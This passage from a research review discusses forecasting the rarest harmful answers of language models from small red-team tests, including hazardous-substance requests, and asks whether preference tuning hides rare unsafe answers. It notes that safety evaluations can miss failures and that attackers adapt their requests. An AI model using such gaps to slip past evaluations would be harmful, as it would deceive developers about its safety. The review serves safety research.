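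Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, which raised the typical error across all forecasts to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

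Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out all other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Sampling full answers is closer to real use, though a keyword can also appear in a harmless warning.

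The forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. If the travel company's test contains no impostors, for example, extending the line won't reveal how the chatbot treats them. People who want harmful answers may also change their requests once they learn what works. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern that holds for rarer prompts. Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test.

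Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to make similar forecasts without relying on a fixed sentence. The forecasts were accurate for new prompts, but this was an easy test. The researchers randomly divided 25 rewordings of each request between the test set and the new prompts, so nearly every request must have appeared in both.

### Does the loss of variety cause missed failures?

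Researchers do not seem to have directly tested whether the loss of variety in preference tuning makes failures harder to find. They have measured that loss and, separately, rare failures that small tests miss, but the connection between the two is an inference.

*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that uniform answers and hidden failures are connected, because safety training moves probability towards refusals but can leave a small chance of an unsafe answer, which then takes many samples to find. The arithmetic is sound, but it concerns the probability of unsafe answers, not variety in general. A model that refused a request in 1,000 different ways would have a higher diversity score than one that gave the same refusal 999 times and then complied, but only the second would have the rare failure.

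Training doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's answers can be more varied than the examples it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

Olmo 3 7B would be a good model for a direct test. In Karouzos and colleagues' study, its Instruct version kept only about a third of the base model's variety, and in Angell and colleagues' experiment it gave harmful answers to the fewest requests. But Angell and colleagues didn't test its earlier checkpoints. Jones and colleagues tested two base models and the assistants built from them, but to check the accuracy of their forecasts rather than the effect of post-training.

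Researchers could test whether preference tuning hides failures by giving each of Olmo 3's published checkpoints the same harmful requests thousands of times. If it does, then after that stage a larger share of the requests that ever produce a failure should produce none in the first few answers. Researchers would also have to report the total number of failures, since a model that fails less often may be safer even if its remaining failures are harder to find.
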